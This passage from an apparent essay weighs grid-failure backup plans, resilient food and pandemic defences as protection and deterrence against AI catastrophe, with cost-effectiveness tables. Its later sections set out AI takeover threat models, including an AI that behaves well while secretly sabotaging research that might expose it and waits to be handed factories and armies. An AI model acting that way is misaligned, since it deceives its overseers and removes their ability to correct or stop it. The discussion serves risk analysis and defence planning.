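An AI, or people using one, could also attack through computer networks. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers a long power grid failure across a region or the whole world. A coordinated cyberattack could cause one, as could an extreme solar storm or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. So could a severe pandemic, if so many workers were ill or afraid that nobody could repair the grid or restart power stations. Without electricity, supplies of fuel, clean water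 and fertilizer would soon fail.

Protecting the grid against solar storms and high-altitude explosions alone would cost about $20 billion in the United States and $100 billion worldwide, and protecting it against cyberattacks would cost more. Denkenberger and colleagues propose a backup plan, costing about $30 million, to help people live without the grid.

The first part is a radio network costing about $5 million. Ten large shortwave stations could send and receive messages across oceans, and 4,000 smaller receivers with their own power could print instructions for local people. About 80% of the world's population would live within 40 km of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor vehicles. The first message would tell people that a plan existed and not to panic. Later ones would explain how to make water safe, build wood-burning stoves and simple farm tools, and convert cars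 into carts for animals to pull. The rest of the money would pay for testing these instructions on untrained people, and for government plans to move people closer to food and water.

Food would come from farming without modern machinery or factory-made fertilizer. Farmers could grow more beans, peas and potatoes, and enrich the soil with wood ash. Denkenberger and colleagues think yields of about 1.3 tonnes per hectare, typical before industrialisation, could feed everyone. At that yield, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would produce almost 2 billion tonnes. With the earlier figures of 4 million kcal per tonne and 2,100 kcal per person per day, that is about a third more than 7.7 billion people need. Even if everyone could reach the food, losses in storage and transport at today's rates would use up nearly all the surplus.

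Denkenberger and colleagues also mention that people might cut off electricity to stop a rogue AI. At present, doing this worldwide could cause mass starvation, so an AI might reasonably doubt that anyone would do it. The threat would be more believable if society knew how to feed itself without the grid. It would do little to deter an AI that had its own protected power supply.

#### The comparison with AI safety

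The 2021 model works much like the resilient-food model by the same four authors. One version uses inputs from Denkenberger and a poll of people who attended a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and the other uses inputs from Sandberg. These are the averages for a worldwide loss of industry.

| Input | Poll version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year (*p*) | 0.3% | 0.09% |
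| Useful life of the preparations (*T*) | 25 years | 20 years |
| Long-term loss (*L*) | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented (*m*) | 40% | 3% |
| Cost (*C*) | $30 million | $50 million |

With these averages, the formula gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future's value per dollar in the poll version and 7.6 × 10⁻¹³ in Sandberg's. The largest cause of this roughly 210-fold difference is the mitigation share, which is 13 times higher in the poll version.

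The published results compare a dollar for these preparations with a dollar for AI safety, after the AI safety field has spent $3 billion.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Poll version: ratio | Poll version: confidence | Sandberg's version: ratio | Sandberg's version: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2021 | 5,000 | Over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| The average dollar | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
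| The last dollar of the programme | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The last dollar is the 30 millionth in the poll version and the 50 millionth in Sandberg's. The 88% comes from the more favourable version, while the other gives even odds and puts AI safety 20 times ahead on average. Both versions strongly favour spending the first small sums, because they assume logarithmic returns and very little money had gone into the work.

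The poll is weak support for the higher figure. People chose from broad ranges, and the model counts every answer of "10% to 100%" as 30%. The poll also had no question about losing a tenth of the world's industry, a case that accounts for about 70% of the poll version's benefit in a hand calculation. For that case, the model uses an average long-term loss of 13% from ALLFED's survey about food shortfalls, a figure that already looked far too high for food. Removing it would cut the lead at the last dollar from 20 to about 6.

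Denkenberger and colleagues say that uncertainty about the model itself would probably lower their confidence. In an online draft, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, they also say that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

The comparison also leaves out deterrence. A backup plan might discourage an attacker who wanted to destroy civilization, but it might also make people less careful about protecting the grid. The modellers had no evidence on which effect is larger, so they set the average net effect at zero. The 88% therefore concerns coping with a loss of industry from any cause, not whether preparation would deter an AI from attacking.

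### Four kinds of AI catastrophe

How much any of this helps depends on who is attacking and how capable the AI is.

| Catastrophe | Measures most likely to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse AI | Respirators, clean air, early detection, secure software, plans for losing electricity | They must be ready before the attack |
| Countries go to war over AI | Shelters, resilient food, plans for losing electricity | They do little for people near the explosions |
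| A limited AI attacks and fails, or seizes only part of the world | All of the above, and ways to shut the AI down | It may try again |
| A vastly superior AI attacks | Probably none | It can use a route that nobody has defended |

#### People who misuse AI

If terrorists or a government used AI to design a disease, the AI would not be in charge afterwards, and survivors could recover as they would from any other pandemic. Resilience should therefore keep most of its value against such an attack, and AI seems to be increasing the danger of one.

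Expert opinion on AI's biological risk has changed quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 research review that concluded AI posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its models were getting close to making bioterrorism substantially more likely. In January 2026, Richard Moulange, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, told Wiblin that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biology. Moulange thought the field had worried too much about complete beginners and too little about groups with moderate skills and resources, and had invested too little in defensive technology.

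AI helps defenders as well as attackers in cybersecurity. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says AI can now do or assist with security work that once required specialised teams, including finding and fixing flaws. Large companies can pay for this help, but many other important organisations can't, and the foundation plans to support them. The foundation also lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures among the technologies needed to respond quickly to biological threats.

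Restricting access to dangerous models is the main alternative to these defences. Tyler John, in *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, expects it to fail, partly because developers can't build lasting safeguards into models that anyone can download. John thinks biodefence is more likely to work than any other approach. Even imperfect restrictions might delay an attack, though, which would help if defenders used the time to build stockpiles.

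#### A war over AI

A government that feared a rival's lead in AI might attack the rival's data centres or power stations, and the fighting could become nuclear. Survivors would face the same fires, fallout and famine as after any other nuclear war, so shelters and food plans would have the same strengths and limits. Plans for coping without electricity would be especially useful, because power grids would be likely targets.

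Preparing for such a war could also lead to an AI takeover. Greenblatt describes a scenario in which the United States and China each build a huge robot army to compete with the other, and the AIs that run the armies then seize power. Respirators would help little against such a takeover, and the AIs might not need to kill anyone.

#### A limited AI

Deterrence by denial is most likely to work against an AI that is dangerous but still needs people, has few robots, or can't be sure its plan will work. If it attacked anyway and failed, pandemic defences and food stocks would save lives, and a functioning government could find and switch off the computers it runs on.

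The value of resilience is harder to judge in a partial takeover. An AI that controlled one country or a network of data centres could grow stronger while people elsewhere survived. Their resilience would help only if people used that time to remove the AI.

#### A vastly superior AI

Greenblatt thinks that a very superhuman AI might quickly invent weapons that gave it overwhelming military power. Demski similarly expects a superintelligence to find a better way to kill people than any humans can think of. If they are right, *w* in the simple model stays close to 1 whatever people build, so there is nothing to deter the AI.

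The speed of AI progress affects how long the world spends in situations where defence is more feasible. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that fast progress would leave little time for people to misuse AI in biology before a superintelligence controlled everything, but also little time to solve alignment. Slow progress would leave more time for misuse, for solving alignment and for building defences, so resilience helps most where misuse is a serious danger and a sudden takeover is less likely.

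### Choosing another route, or waiting

Even a limited AI could respond to good pandemic defences by choosing a different plan. Greenblatt thinks the most plausible route to a takeover may be one in which the AI never needs to attack. It behaves well, secretly sabotages the research that might expose it, and waits until people have handed over their factories and armies. Filters and respirators would not prevent this kind of takeover.

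Blocking the AI's best plan therefore lowers its chance of success only to that of its next best plan. If a biological attack would succeed 90% of the time and the next best plan 70%, even a perfect defence against disease reduces the AI's chance of success by only 20 percentage points, or 22% of the original risk. The next best plan may be to wait. If the AI holds back because it has a 70% chance of taking over later, people gain time and the AI is somewhat less likely to succeed, but they are still in great danger.

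The first section's example put the chance of catastrophe at 10% over 20 years. If that were the chance of an AI takeover, and one takeover in ten would begin with a biological attack, pushing those AIs into their second-best plan would prevent 2.2% of takeovers:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.0022

With *L* at 1, a $1 billion programme would gain about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the future's value per dollar. The earlier estimate for Snyder-Beattie's plan against biological catastrophes was 10⁻¹¹, so deterring AI would add about a fifth to that. The inputs are illustrative, and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the biological risk may already include attacks by an AI. These results suggest that deterring AI is a useful extra benefit of pandemic defences, but the case for them rests mostly on protection against other attackers.

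Waiting could help people more than this calculation allows. Greenblatt hopes to make misaligned AIs' chances of success fall over time by using AI to improve safety research and oversight. An AI would then have to act early, when people might catch it, or keep doing useful work while its opportunity disappeared. Physical defences could support this strategy by making an early attack less likely to succeed. But if AI capabilities grew faster than the safeguards, waiting would favour the AI.

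Kokotajlo also doubts that protecting every possible victim is always practical. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. Kokotajlo thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned, since weaker misaligned ones would matter much less. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting down threats and use it to attack.

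### Complacency and neglect

Pandemic defences could create the same moral hazard as food plans, by making companies and governments more willing to take risks with AI. If a pandemic programme prevented 2.2% of takeovers, but confidence in it raised the chance of a takeover by a little over 2%, the two effects would cancel out. Because the margin is so narrow, nobody should present the programme as a reason to relax about AI. It would still protect people against ordinary pandemics and human attackers, so there is good reason to justify it on those grounds.

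Supporters of resilience do not generally offer it as a substitute for making AI safer. Buterin still favours alignment research, rules that make AI companies more open about their work, and slowing the development of superintelligence.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad range of defences, not just alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning one company's models would not stop someone from misusing another's. They think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome these limits.

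Kapoor and colleagues published this argument to announce a new organisation that will study resilience, so they have an interest in calling the subject neglected. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) describes a similar gap, finding detailed discussion of how to build and align advanced AI but little about how to prepare society for it.

Their idea of resilience is much broader than refuges and food. It includes reforming institutions and coping with disruption to work, and doesn't specifically support bunkers. It is also less persuasive to anyone who expects a vastly superior AI soon. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI can't yet do open-ended research, citing a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If that remains true for some years, there will be more time to stockpile respirators, improve the air in buildings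 and secure power grids before an AI exists that could get around these defences.
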